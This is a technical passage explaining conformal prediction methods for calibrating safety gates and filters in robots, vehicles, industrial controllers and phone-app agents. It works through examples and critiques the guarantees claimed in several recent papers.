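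### Split conformal prediction

The most common conformal method is split conformal prediction, which splits the data into a training set and a calibration set. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use it to correct an overly optimistic safety estimate.

1. Train the model on the training set and then leave it unchanged.
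2. Give each of the n calibration examples a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse the model's prediction was.
3. Choose an error limit α, sort the scores, and take the kth smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For each new example, allow for an error as large as this value.

Suppose a model predicts a car's braking distance, and the score is the true distance minus the prediction, in metres. With 19 calibration stops and a limit of 5%, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the designer takes the largest of the 19 scores. If that score is 1.2 metres, the designer adds 1.2 metres to every later prediction. The braking distance at the next stop then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the corrected prediction.

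This follows from exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration examples and the new one could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy it. The new stop is then equally likely to have the largest of the 20 errors, the second largest, or any other rank. The corrected prediction fails only if the new error is the largest, which has a probability of 1 in 20. In general, the new score exceeds the kth smallest calibration score with a probability of at most

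1 − k/(n + 1) ≤ α

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so it holds for small samples, any error distribution and any model. But it requires the designer to fix the model and the scoring rule before looking at the calibration set.

### Calibrating on violations alone

To keep the false admission rate at or below α, the designer calibrates the gate on n examples, all of them unsafe. The estimator's worst mistakes are the unsafe actions with the lowest estimated risk, so the threshold comes from the low end of these examples' risk estimates. Let m be (n + 1)α rounded down. The gate admits an action only if its estimated risk is below the mth-lowest value in the calibration set. A new unsafe action passes only if it ranks among the m lowest of all n + 1, which happens with probability m/(n + 1).

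With 50 violations and a limit of 5%, 51 × 0.05 is 2.55, so m is 2. If the three lowest estimates are 0.02, 0.07 and 0.11, the gate admits only actions that score below 0.07, and its expected false admission rate is 2/51, or 3.9%. A threshold at the third-lowest estimate would raise this to 5.9%. With a limit of 1%, 51 × 0.01 is less than 1, so the gate can't admit any actions unless the calibration set has at least 99 violations. The table shows which calibration score an action's estimate must stay below.

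| Violations in the calibration set | 10% limit | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2nd-lowest | Lowest | Admit nothing |
| 50 | 5th-lowest | 2nd-lowest | Admit nothing |
| 99 | 10th-lowest | 5th-lowest | Lowest |
| 299 | 30th-lowest | 15th-lowest | 3rd-lowest |

By the binomial formula, an error-free test needs 299 violations to support a false admission rate below 1%. The conformal method needs only 99 because its guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, but not necessarily for the one actually drawn. Tabbara and colleagues note that the true error rate varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution. With 99 violations and a limit of 1%, the true false admission rate exceeds 1% for 37% of calibration sets and 3% for about 5% of them. With 50 violations and a limit of 5%, it exceeds 5% for 28% of sets.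 A designer who wants 95% confidence in the 1% limit still needs 299 violations, with the threshold at the lowest score.

The guarantee also averages over all kinds of violation. If 4% of a robot's falls happen on bridges, a gate could admit all of them and still meet a 5% limit on the share of falls admitted.

With a bad estimator, the gate meets the limit by refusing more actions. If the estimator's scores are unrelated to danger, a gate that admits 4% of unsafe actions will also admit only 4% of safe ones and refuse the other 96%. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the gate can meet a 5% limit while refusing about 10% of safe actions.

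### Pouring from an opaque bottle

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) showed how the quality of the estimator affects refusals. A robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and it was not supposed to spill more than five grains. One world model used only a camera, which showed spills but not the contents of the bottle. A second model also used a touch sensor on the gripper. Each model predicted the probability of a spill at every point in a planned sequence of 16 actions, and the gate stopped the arm if the highest probability reached a threshold.

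For calibration, they let the arm spill rice 50 times without a gate. The camera-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused the spills, and the model with touch for only one. They set a limit of 12%, which puts the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 predictions. They then ran each gate 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

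| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Full bottle: rice spilled | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: pouring allowed | 18% | 60% |

The arm spilled in 7 of 50 trials with each gate, which is consistent with the 12% limit. The camera-only gate allowed 7 dangerous pours and 9 harmless ones, so the trials give no real evidence that it could tell them apart. It stayed close to the limit by stopping the arm in more than 80% of all trials.

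The guarantee in this experiment covers a whole pour, although the gate checks a new sequence after every eight actions. A spill can happen only if the gate admits the sequence that causes it, and Kim and colleagues ended each trial at the first refusal. If the arm had retried after each refusal, each attempt would have been another chance to spill. At 12% per attempt, ten independent attempts would give a 72% chance of at least one spill.

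### Conformal risk control

Calibrating only on violations ignores how often the policy proposes unsafe actions. Conformal risk control accounts for this frequency by calibrating on safe and unsafe proposals in their natural proportions and limiting the average loss. For a gate, the loss is 1 if an action is both unsafe and admitted, and 0 otherwise.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use this method to protect people from AI agents that operate phone apps. They choose the loosest threshold that satisfies

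(violations admitted in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the left side is the number of admitted violations plus one, divided by 1,000. The limit therefore allows at most 9 admitted violations, so the threshold goes just below the tenth-lowest score among the unsafe examples. The added 1 covers the worst case, in which the next action is also an admitted violation.

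To see why this works, suppose the designer already knew the outcome of the next action. They could then choose a threshold at which admitted violations make up at most a fraction α of all n + 1 examples. Because the examples are exchangeable, the next action is equally likely to be any one of them, so the probability that it is an admitted violation is at most α. The real threshold is at least as strict because its formula assumes the worst case for the next action. A stricter threshold never admits more violations, so the bound still holds.

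The argument doesn't require the scores to be probabilities. CORA trains its action-scoring network with extra weight on harmful examples, which inflates the scores. This causes no problem here because calibration depends only on the order of the scores.

### The difference between joint and conditional risk

The limit applies to admitted violations as a share of all proposals. This joint rate is easy to confuse with the false admission rate, which is the share of unsafe proposals that are admitted, and with the share of admitted actions that are unsafe. The table compares these rates for three gates that each receive 10,000 proposals.

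| Gate | Unsafe proposals | Unsafe actions admitted | All actions admitted | Joint rate | False admission rate | Unsafe share of admitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example gate | 200 | 20 | 9,330 | 0.2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| One that misses half the violations | 200 | 100 | 9,410 | 1% | 50% | 1.1% |
| One that admits a tenth of all proposals at random | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 10% |

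All three gates meet a 1% limit on the joint rate. The second does so while admitting half of all unsafe actions, because only 2% of proposals are unsafe. If fewer than 1% of proposals were unsafe, a gate could admit everything and still meet the limit. The third gate ignores the scores completely, and one in ten of the actions it admits is unsafe. In general,

unsafe share of admitted actions ≤ α / share of proposals admitted

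so the more a gate refuses, the less a joint limit reveals about the actions it lets through.

Feng and colleagues interpret a 1% limit as a promise that at most 1% of automatically executed actions are harmful, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. If the gate executes 10% of the proposals, up to 10% of the executed actions could be harmful. Limiting this share directly is harder because the proof requires a loss that never falls as the threshold loosens. A looser threshold admits more safe actions as well as more harmful ones, so the harmful share can fall.

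In CORA, refused actions go to a second network, which can prompt the user for confirmation, prompt the agent to reconsider, or abort the task. Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 150 tasks that could lead to harm, such as making an unwanted payment or disclosing private data. Its harm rate was 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for AutoGLM, one of the phone agents tested without a gate. CORA was much better at deciding when to intervene, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and needless interventions) of 85%, compared with 40% for AutoGLM. But it intervened needlessly in 19% of cases, compared with under 2% for AutoGLM.

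These tasks came from a different source than the calibration data, so the conformal guarantee did not apply to them. Even if it had, a joint limit of 5%, the value used in the ablation tests, would not have constrained an agent whose harm rate was already below it, at 3.6%. With the 1,075 calibration examples from those tests, that limit allows up to 52 harmful actions through the gate.

One ablation shows that the fallback also matters. When fixed rules replaced the second network, the system exceeded the 5% limit at every threshold tested. The fallback does not affect which of a given set of proposals the gate admits, so the extra harm presumably came from the handling of refused actions, which the conformal limit does not cover.

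### From single steps to whole rollouts

A limit on each step guarantees almost nothing over a long episode. If the joint rate of admission and violation is at most 1% per step, adding the limits over 200 steps gives a bound of 200% on the probability of admitting at least one violation, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

Conformal risk control needs at least 19,999 calibration examples to guarantee a violation risk of at most 0.005% per step, the level that keeps the risk over a whole episode at 1%. With exactly 19,999 examples, the gate could not admit any violations in the calibration set. Taking the examples from a hundred episodes would not be enough, because steps from the same episode resemble each other and are not exchangeable with a step from a new one.

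Tabbara and colleagues avoided this last problem by taking only one state from each calibration run. In their simulation, a car overtakes another on a road with oncoming traffic. Its ordinary controller ignores the other cars and breaches the constraints in 46% of drives. A learned value function determines when a fallback policy takes over. The function is positive where it predicts that the fallback can keep the car safe.

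For each of 10,000 calibration states, they ran the fallback and measured how far the learned value exceeded the value the fallback achieved. They used the conformal method with a limit of 6% to turn these errors into a margin, then subtracted it from every learned value so that the fallback would take over sooner. They repeated this for five networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

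| Network | Margin | Drives with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |

The networks with larger margins had more breaches. A large margin means the network often overstates safety by a lot, and subtracting the margin did not make up for this. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that large margins made the fallback take over far from any danger, in states that were rare in its training. Each network had only 50 test drives, so a single breach adds two percentage points to its breach rate, and only the 22% rate is clearly different from the others.

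The 6% limit applies to the error in the value of one state, not to breaches per drive, and it holds only if that state is exchangeable with the calibration states. But the calibration drives used the gate without the margin, and adding the margin changed which states the car reached. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this change can invalidate the exchangeability assumption.

An ensemble of the five networks keeps the ordinary controller running if any one of the corrected values is positive. It had breaches in 4% or 6% of drives, depending on the method for choosing among the five fallbacks. This rule depends on the highest of the five values, whereas the pessimistic ensembles described earlier use the most cautious estimate. Each network has up to a 6% chance of overstating safety by more than its margin, so the chance that at least one of the five does so could be as high as 30%.

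To obtain a guarantee for complete drives, Tabbara and colleagues add a second stage. They freeze the policy, run it from N new random starting positions and count the k drives with a breach. They then model the probability of a safe drive as a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. Its 5th percentile is the same 95% confidence limit that the binomial test gives. With two breaches in 50 drives, for example, the true breach rate could be as high as 12% at that confidence level. This stage tests the final policy under the conditions it will face, so errors in the value function do not invalidate the guarantee. The drives must be new because, if a designer uses 50 drives to pick the best of several filters, the results on those drives will be too favourable to certify the chosen filter.

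### A score for the whole rollout

A conformal score can also cover a complete run. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, do this for a simulated vehicle that must avoid circular obstacles with only noisy measurements of its position. They compute a control barrier-value function, a reachability value function adapted so that a controller can use it to correct each action. They compute it from known equations of motion, so the main uncertainty is the vehicle's position and speed.

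The score is the largest error in the estimated state at any sampled moment of a run, so each run counts as one calibration example, however long it is. With 500 runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold was the 476th-smallest score, 0.074. The filter in effect enlarges every obstacle by this distance, plus a small allowance for errors that grow between samples. If the error stays within that distance throughout a run, the vehicle can't hit an obstacle, so the guarantee of at least 95% safety covers the whole five-second run.

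The 0.02-second time step gives 250 steps in five seconds. Dividing the 5% limit equally among them would leave 0.02% per step and require at least 4,999 runs. Scoring each run as a whole needs far less data because it does not limit the error at each step separately.

Exchangeability between runs is still a strong assumption. The calibration runs used random disturbances, which partly cancel out over time. A steady push at the model's maximum strength, 0.1, would put the velocity estimate off by 0.5 after five seconds, almost seven times the calibrated limit.

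The calibration is also circular, because the error limit changes the filter, and the filter can change the runs that determine the error limit. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore generate runs with the filter in place and repeat the calibration until the limit stops changing. In their example, the control input doesn't affect the estimation error, so the problem doesn't arise, but a learned gate usually affects which errors occur when it is in use.

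The proof also requires accurate measurements of the true state during calibration, known dynamics, and valid limits on how fast errors grow. Jahanshahi and Chen report that safety in the simulation exceeded 95%, but they give no breach rate and tested only one scenario. Their guarantee covers errors in estimating the state, but it would not cover errors in the value function if a neural network had learned it.

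### Approving a whole policy

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) treat an entire trained policy as one example. Their system decides whether an industrial plant should use a learned policy or keep its conventional controller. They tested it on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant.

The system first searches for conditions, such as sensor noise and delays, in which the policy comes close to failing. From the results, a network produces a predicted risk p̂ between 0 and 1. Separate scenarios, drawn from the agreed operating conditions, then determine the true label. The label y is 1 (unsafe) if the policy fails in more than 5% of these scenarios, and 0 otherwise. The conformal score is

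max(0, y − p̂)

A safe policy always scores zero. An unsafe policy scores the amount by which its predicted risk falls short of 1.

Jang and colleagues use 500 calibration policies and a limit of 10%, so the cut-off q is the 451st-smallest score. The system approves a policy if p̂ + q is at most 0.05, rejects it if p̂ alone is above 0.05, and otherwise abstains, which leaves the conventional controller in place.

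Since p̂ can't be negative, the system can approve a policy only if q is 0.05 or less, so at most 49 of the 500 calibration scores can be above 0.05. An unsafe policy has a score above 0.05 whenever its predicted risk is below 0.95. If 150 of the calibration policies are unsafe, for example, the network has to give at least 101 of them a predicted risk of 0.95 or more, or the system will never approve any policy.

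If 49 or fewer of the calibration policies are unsafe, q is zero whatever the network predicts. The system then approves every policy with a predicted risk of at most 0.05. The 10% limit adds little protection here, because fewer than a tenth of the calibration policies are unsafe anyway. Jang and colleagues do not report q, so it is unclear how close their system came to either extreme.

Conformal risk control would avoid this sudden change. With the same 500 policies and 10% limit, it would let 49 unsafe policies through and set the threshold just below the 50th-lowest predicted risk among the unsafe ones, whatever that value is.

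In the experiments, 4.4% of the policies that DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. DEPLOY-RL reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases. The proof gives a much weaker guarantee than the 4.4% rate. It limits the probability that a policy is both unsafe and approved to 10%, so if DEPLOY-RL approved half of all policies, up to 20% of the approved policies could be unsafe.

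The guarantee also requires the new policy to come from the same process as the calibration policies, which Jang and colleagues trained with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random seeds. An engineer who trains 20 policies and submits only the one that looks best violates this requirement, and Jang and colleagues list such selection among the things that invalidate the guarantee.

A correctly approved policy can still fail. A policy that fails in 5% of scenarios counts as safe, but it has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 independent runs. A run counts as a failure when a weighted combination of the violation rate, the tail risk and the recovery time exceeds 0.2, so a run with a few constraint violations can still count as a success.

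### When only one component is calibrated

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) calibrates only one part of a safety filter. The filter lets a user specify a danger by showing the robot a picture of it, such as objects lying in a forbidden part of a table. One network measures how similar the robot's current situation is to the picture. A reachability critic, trained on this measure, predicts how similar the situation will become even if the robot does its best to avoid the danger. The filter's gate compares this prediction with a threshold.

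The conformal step sets this threshold from pairs of images that should count as similar. In a car simulation, these were pairs in which the car's positions were less than half a metre apart. With a limit of 0.5%, the threshold should classify at least 99.5% of such pairs as similar.

Agrawal and colleagues then started the car from 250 positions where a safe escape existed and let the fallback policy drive. It kept the car out of the forbidden zone in 92.4% of runs and failed in the other 19. This 7.6% failure rate is about 15 times the calibrated limit but does not contradict it, because the limit covers only the recognition of a danger that is already present. The fallback drove throughout the test, so a better threshold for handing over control would not have prevented these failures.

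The critic also misclassified about 8% of unsafe states as safe, assuming that safe is the positive class. The published table doesn't label the positive class, but this reading is likely because the figures are consistent only if safe states are the large majority. A version trained on the car's exact position instead of images kept the car safe in 98.8% of runs, so most of the failures probably came from learning with images.

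Agrawal and colleagues prove that applying the calibrated threshold to the critic is correct if the critic is exact. They acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover the learned critic, whose errors they assume are small. Calibrating the critic itself would require knowing which states are truly unsafe, which is possible in a small simulation but rarely for a physical robot.

The guarantee for the similarity measure is also an average over many pairs of images, whereas a user chooses one picture and keeps it for the whole task. The measure could fail completely for one picture in 200, work perfectly for the others, and still meet the 0.5% limit, but a user who chose one of the failing pictures would have no protection.

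## What can conformal methods guarantee when the data change?

A conformal guarantee covers cases like those in the calibration set, but a new threshold changes which cases the agent meets. Suppose a designer calibrates a gate on unsafe proposals from a robot that ran without one. The gate admits 1% of the unsafe proposals on a bridge, which make up 90% of the calibration set, and 41% of those on a staircase, which make up the other 10%. The overall false admission rate is 5%, as the designer intended. Once the gate is on, it blocks most of the dangerous bridge crossings, so the robot tries the stairs more often. If half of the unsafe proposals now come from the stairs, the false admission rate rises to 21%, although neither the estimator nor the threshold has changed.

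Recalibrating on the new data tightens the threshold, which changes the robot's route again. Jahanshahi and Chen repeated their calibration until the limit stopped changing, but a learned gate may never converge, and a policy that is still learning keeps shifting the data. Some methods therefore correct the calibration data for the new policy before deployment. Others adjust the threshold after each error observed during use, or infer how the dynamics have changed.

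### Reweighting the calibration examples

A designer who knows how much more often each calibration example would occur under the new policy can weight it accordingly. The weight w is the same ratio of new to old probability that bounds a gate's error rate after a change of policy. Weighted conformal methods give example i the share

wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_next)

where w_next is the weight of the next, unseen action. For conformal risk control, the designer adds up the shares of the admitted violations, plus the share of the next action in case it is one too, and keeps the total at or below the limit. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule.

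Unequal weights make the rule much stricter. With 999 examples and a 1% limit, the ordinary rule allows 9 admitted violations. If 50 of the examples come from the stairs and the new policy takes half of its actions there, each stairs example has a weight of 10, and each of the others about 0.53. The next action may also be on the stairs, where it alone would make up 0.99% of the total weight, so the rule allows no admitted violations anywhere. The 999 examples are equivalent to only about 190 equally weighted ones, by the standard formula that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

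*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to 2019 work by Tibshirani and colleagues, which covers a change in the inputs when the outcome for a given input stays the same. Later versions allow the new policy to depend on the calibration data, first for one round of updates and then for several. All of these methods need the correct ratio, and the exact guarantee no longer holds if the ratio is estimated from data. A designer can compute the ratio for a change of policy, because a policy network gives the probability of each action, but the ratio is unknown for a change in the environment such as a wet floor.

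These methods also assume the new policy is fixed in advance. If the designer uses them to pick the least conservative policy that looks safe, selection bias invalidates the guarantee.

### Capping the distance from a safe policy

Conformal policy control makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. It starts from a policy π₀ that the designer already knows to be safe enough and a new policy π that someone has trained for reward. It then mixes the two by capping the ratio between their action probabilities at β:

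π_β(a|x) is proportional to min(π(a|x), β · π₀(a|x))

Here x is the context, meaning whatever the agent sees before it acts. A very small cap gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the new policy.

Suppose the safe policy takes a bold action 10% of the time and a cautious one otherwise, while the new policy takes the bold action 80% of the time. The bold action causes a violation 20% of the time and the cautious one 1%. The designer has 200 examples from the safe policy, with 4 violations among 20 bold actions and 2 among 180 cautious ones. The last column of the table applies the weighted rule to these examples, assuming the worst case for the next action.

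| Cap β | Share of bold actions | True risk | Calibrated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 10.5% | 12.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| 8 | 80% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

The program tests the caps from smallest to largest and stops at the first one that fails. With a limit of 10%, it accepts 0.2 and 1, rejects 2, and deploys the policy with a cap of 1. It searches upwards because the estimated risk may not always rise with the cap. A search that started from the largest cap could stop at a high one whose estimate fell below the limit by chance.

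To run the capped policy, the program uses rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability

min(1, β · π₀(a|x) / π(a|x))

or else draws again. With a cap of 1, it accepts every cautious action and one in eight bold ones, so it needs 3.3 draws on average. For small caps, it is more efficient to draw from the safe policy and apply a similar test. The designer can change the risk limit later without retraining either policy.

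Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where α is the limit, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the chosen cap depends on any one calibration example. If swapping one example would move the cap from 1 to 2 in 5% of cases, and otherwise leave it alone, ε is 5%. For a limit of 10% and a maximum loss of 1, the guaranteed level is then 14.5%.

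The theorem assumes that the safe policy's true risk is within the limit, that the program can compute every policy's action probabilities, and that the distribution of contexts does not change. It also requires each policy to give some probability to every action the others might take. Mixing a little of the safe policy into the new one can ensure this. Computing the exact weights requires a sum over all possible orderings of the data, which is too slow, so Prinster and colleagues treat the earlier policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the program they ran. The guarantee is also marginal, so the policy can exceed the limit in some contexts.

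Before the method can start, the safe policy would have to complete 299 episodes without a failure to confirm, at 95% confidence, that its probability of failure is at most 1% per episode.

### Three experiments without a long control task

The first of the three main experiments tested an extension of conformal risk control to losses that the original proof doesn't cover, such as the harmful share of admitted actions. The extension accepts a threshold only if every more cautious threshold also passes. Prinster and colleagues used it to remove doubtful claims from GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions, a task that did not involve policy control. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the false share of the remaining claims stayed at or below the target at every level tested. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives.

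In the second experiment, a program chose which records to add to its training data for three prediction tasks, involving a robot arm, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. Prinster and colleagues used an artificial rule to label some records infeasible and set a 20% limit on the share of infeasible choices. Conformal policy control met the limit while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended lower than without a limit, possibly because infeasible records were of little use for training.

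The third experiment used a language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 symbols, a synthetic stand-in for designing biological molecules. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Conformal policy control kept the share near the chosen limits, and limits above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control. In a supplementary test on a two-dimensional search problem, conformal policy control kept violations well below a limit of 40%, while an existing method for constrained search exceeded that limit at each of three settings.

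None of these is a long control task. Each action is a single answer, record, sequence or point, and the "rounds" are policy updates, not steps in an episode. The limits are also far looser than a robot needs. Keeping the risk at 0.005% per step requires at least 19,999 calibration examples without weighting, and even a largest weight of 2 would raise that minimum to about 40,000.

In a control task, the context is the current state, and earlier actions determine which states the agent reaches. Capping the ratio at each step therefore doesn't keep the contexts stable. The designer could treat a whole episode as one action. The unknown dynamics then cancel from the ratio, since they are the same under both policies, but the ratios for the individual steps multiply. A cap of 2 on a 200-step episode lets the ratio grow by an average of only 0.35% per step. Rejection sampling would also have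 to reject complete episodes before the agent carried them out, which requires an accurate simulator.

### Decisions about one person at a time

Another method has a similar name but solves a different problem. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) consider whether to give a person a treatment when the outcome is either good or bad. The treatment harms a person if their outcome would be good without it but bad with it. If a treatment helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40%, maximising the average outcome means treating everyone, including the 40% it harms.

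Jin and Egami's method calculates a conformal p-value for each new person, which is small when harm is unlikely, and treats only people whose p-value is at or below α. In a randomised experiment, this keeps the probability that a new person is both treated and harmed at or below α, whatever model produced the scores. Nobody can observe this harm, because that would require seeing the same person's outcome with and without treatment, so Jin and Egami replace the missing label with an observable proxy. A gate has the same problem with refused actions, because nobody sees what they would have led to.

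Conformal policy control measures change from a known safe policy, while conformal policy learning measures it from no treatment, which by definition causes no harm. Conformal policy learning doesn't need to correct for its own effect on the data, because it assumes that each new person comes from the same population regardless of earlier decisions. A robot's next state depends on its last action, so this guarantee doesn't carry over to control. The guarantee also limits the share of all people who are both treated and harmed, so with a 5% limit, more than 5% of the people treated could be harmed.

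### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't need to know how the data will change. At each step it predicts a quantity, adds a margin based on past prediction errors, and then checks the prediction against what happened. The margin covers a share 1 − α_t of the past errors, where α_t is a working level that changes after every step:

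α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, λ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.05, each success raises the level by 0.0025 and shrinks the margin. Each error lowers the level by 0.0475, so 19 successes offset one error.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps, the level has moved from its starting point by λ times the difference between αT and the number of errors. The level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the margin is unlimited, so no error can occur and the level rises. Above 1, the method counts every step as an error and the level falls. The average error rate therefore differs from the target by at most

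(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (λT)

With a step size of 0.05 and a starting level of 5%, the average miscoverage rate after T steps is within 20/T of the target. That is 2 percentage points after 1,000 steps, but 20 after 100. The proof makes no assumption about the data, so the guarantee holds on wet floors and for policies that are still learning. It also holds for a useless predictor, which can reach the target by alternating between an unlimited margin and none.

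The 20 points cover deviations in both directions, but the formula overstates how many excess errors can occur when counting from the first step. The level starts at 0.05 and can't fall below −0.0475, so the number of errors never exceeds 5% of the steps by more than two.

Later in the run, errors can cluster. Suppose a walking robot takes 380 actions on easy ground without an error, even as the margin shrinks. The level rises from 0.05 to 1. If the robot then steps onto ice, it can make 22 errors in a row before the level drops below 0 and the margin becomes unlimited. The error rate over all 402 actions is 5.5%, close to the target, but at 50 actions a second the robot has spent almost half a second on ice with too little margin. A larger step size shortens these runs of errors but makes the margin change more after each error.

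### Adapting a learned safety filter

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, April 2026) applies this update to a reachability critic in a method called ACoFi. The critic learns from camera images, and a positive value means safe. An ordinary filter compares the value with a fixed threshold. ACoFi raises that threshold by a margin that depends on how far the critic has recently overestimated safety.

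ACoFi measures an overestimate by waiting one step and then using the new image to recompute the critic's training target. The step counts as an error if the critic's earlier value exceeds this target by more than the margin. In the long run, the share of errors is at most the chosen rate, such as 20%.

The guarantee therefore covers how closely the critic's value matches a later value from the same critic, not whether the car is actually safe. If the networks don't detect an obstacle in the image, the value can stay high both before and after the car hits it, and ACoFi records no error. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and do not assume that the fallback is safe. They argue that errors in the learned value probably accompany real changes in safety, which is plausible when noise affects the car's motion but not when the networks don't detect the hazard.

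ACoFi was tested on two tasks. In the first, a simulated car had to drive round two obstacles while random disturbances changed its speed, its steering or both, with 16 runs of about 600 steps per setting. The second was a harder Safety-Gymnasium task called CarGoal, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps. In the table, the target error rate is 20%, and a low-value step is one where the learned value fell below the limit.

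| Task | Low-value steps per run, fixed threshold | Low-value steps, ACoFi | Fallback steps, fixed threshold | Fallback steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, familiar dynamics | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10 | 22 |
| Car, random steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18 | 26 |
| Car, random speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 14 | 22 |
| Car, both disturbances | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18 | 26 |
| CarGoal | 140 | 36 | 435 | 424 |

ACoFi had fewer low-value steps in every setting. On CarGoal it did so without using the fallback more, and with a target of 10% it had 20 such steps. Both filters cut the number of goals the car reached there, from 5.9 per run without a filter to about 1.2 with either one. The table counts low learned values rather than collisions, so it does not show how much true safety improved.

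The guarantee can't explain the improvement, because a 20% limit allows 200 errors in 1,000 steps and the fixed threshold had only 140 low-value steps. Huriot and colleagues also apply the 20% limit to the task policy's steps alone, but the proof covers only the error rate over all steps. On CarGoal, the task policy chose about 576 of the 1,000 actions, so if all 200 permitted errors fell on those, its error rate would be about 35%.

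### Giving severe violations more weight

The standard update treats a near miss and a serious crash alike. In May 2026, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replaced err_t in the update with

err_t · (1 + β · cost)

where the cost is 0 if the constraint held and up to 1 for the worst violation. In this formula, β sets how much severity matters. With β at 10, a target of 5% and a step size of 0.05, an error without a violation lowers the level by 0.0475 as before. The worst violation lowers it by 0.5475, and it takes 219 successes to offset that.

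Unlike ACoFi, this method checks its predictions against the true constraint, such as the measured distance to a wall. The controller may take an action only if the predicted distance exceeds the margin. If the robot hits the wall anyway, the prediction was wrong by more than the margin, so every violation counts as an error. The long-run violation rate is therefore at most α, and the long-run average cost is at most α/β. In the example, these limits are 5% and 0.5%.

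The proof assumes that some action always passes the check, even when the margin is at its maximum. Wu and colleagues suggest an emergency stop or hovering as this action. A car already too close to a wall to stop has no such action.

The tests used four simulated control problems, each designed so that better task performance pushed the system towards a violation. In one example with changing dynamics, the standard update led to ten violations before the system recovered, and the cost-aware update led to one. The next table shows results for MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb a hill. Lower values are better in every column.

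| Update | Target error rate | Steps in violation | Violation cost per 1,000 steps | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 5.98% | 3.76 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 10% | 1.53% | 0.79 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 1% | 0.89% | 0.23 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 1% | 0.30% | 0.07 | −1.88 |

At the same target, the cost-aware update was much safer than the standard update and slightly worse at the task. But the standard update with a 1% target did better on all three measures than the cost-aware update with a 10% target. Much of the benefit on this problem may therefore come from extra penalties making the controller more cautious overall, which a designer could also achieve by lowering the target. Only the cost-aware update, however, gives an explicit limit on the average cost.

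### Inferring how the dynamics have changed

An agent can also try to work out what has changed. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, consider robots whose mass, friction or gravity differs between episodes without their being told. A set of networks g₁ to g_k, trained beforehand on a million simulated steps, predicts the next state as

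b₁ · g₁(s, a) + … + b_k · g_k(s, a)

The networks stay fixed, and the program fits only the numbers b₁ to b_k to the robot's recent movements by least squares. This is fast enough to repeat as the robot moves. The policy also receives these numbers, so it can act differently on a slippery floor.

When the robot is close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each one leads. It subtracts a margin from the predicted distance to the hazard, which it sets by adaptive conformal inference with a target error rate of 2%. Suppose the current limit on the prediction error is 5 centimetres. The predicted positions of the robot and the hazard could both be off by that much, so an action passes only if the predicted distance is more than 10 centimetres. The shield picks at random among the safest actions that pass. If none pass, it takes the one with the best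 score.

The theorem connects the prediction error to the average cost, which here is the share of steps with a violation. Let δ be the probability that the prediction error exceeds its limit, and ε̄ the probability that the shield finds no action that passes. A violation requires one or the other, so the long-run average cost is at most

δ + ε̄ · (1 − δ)

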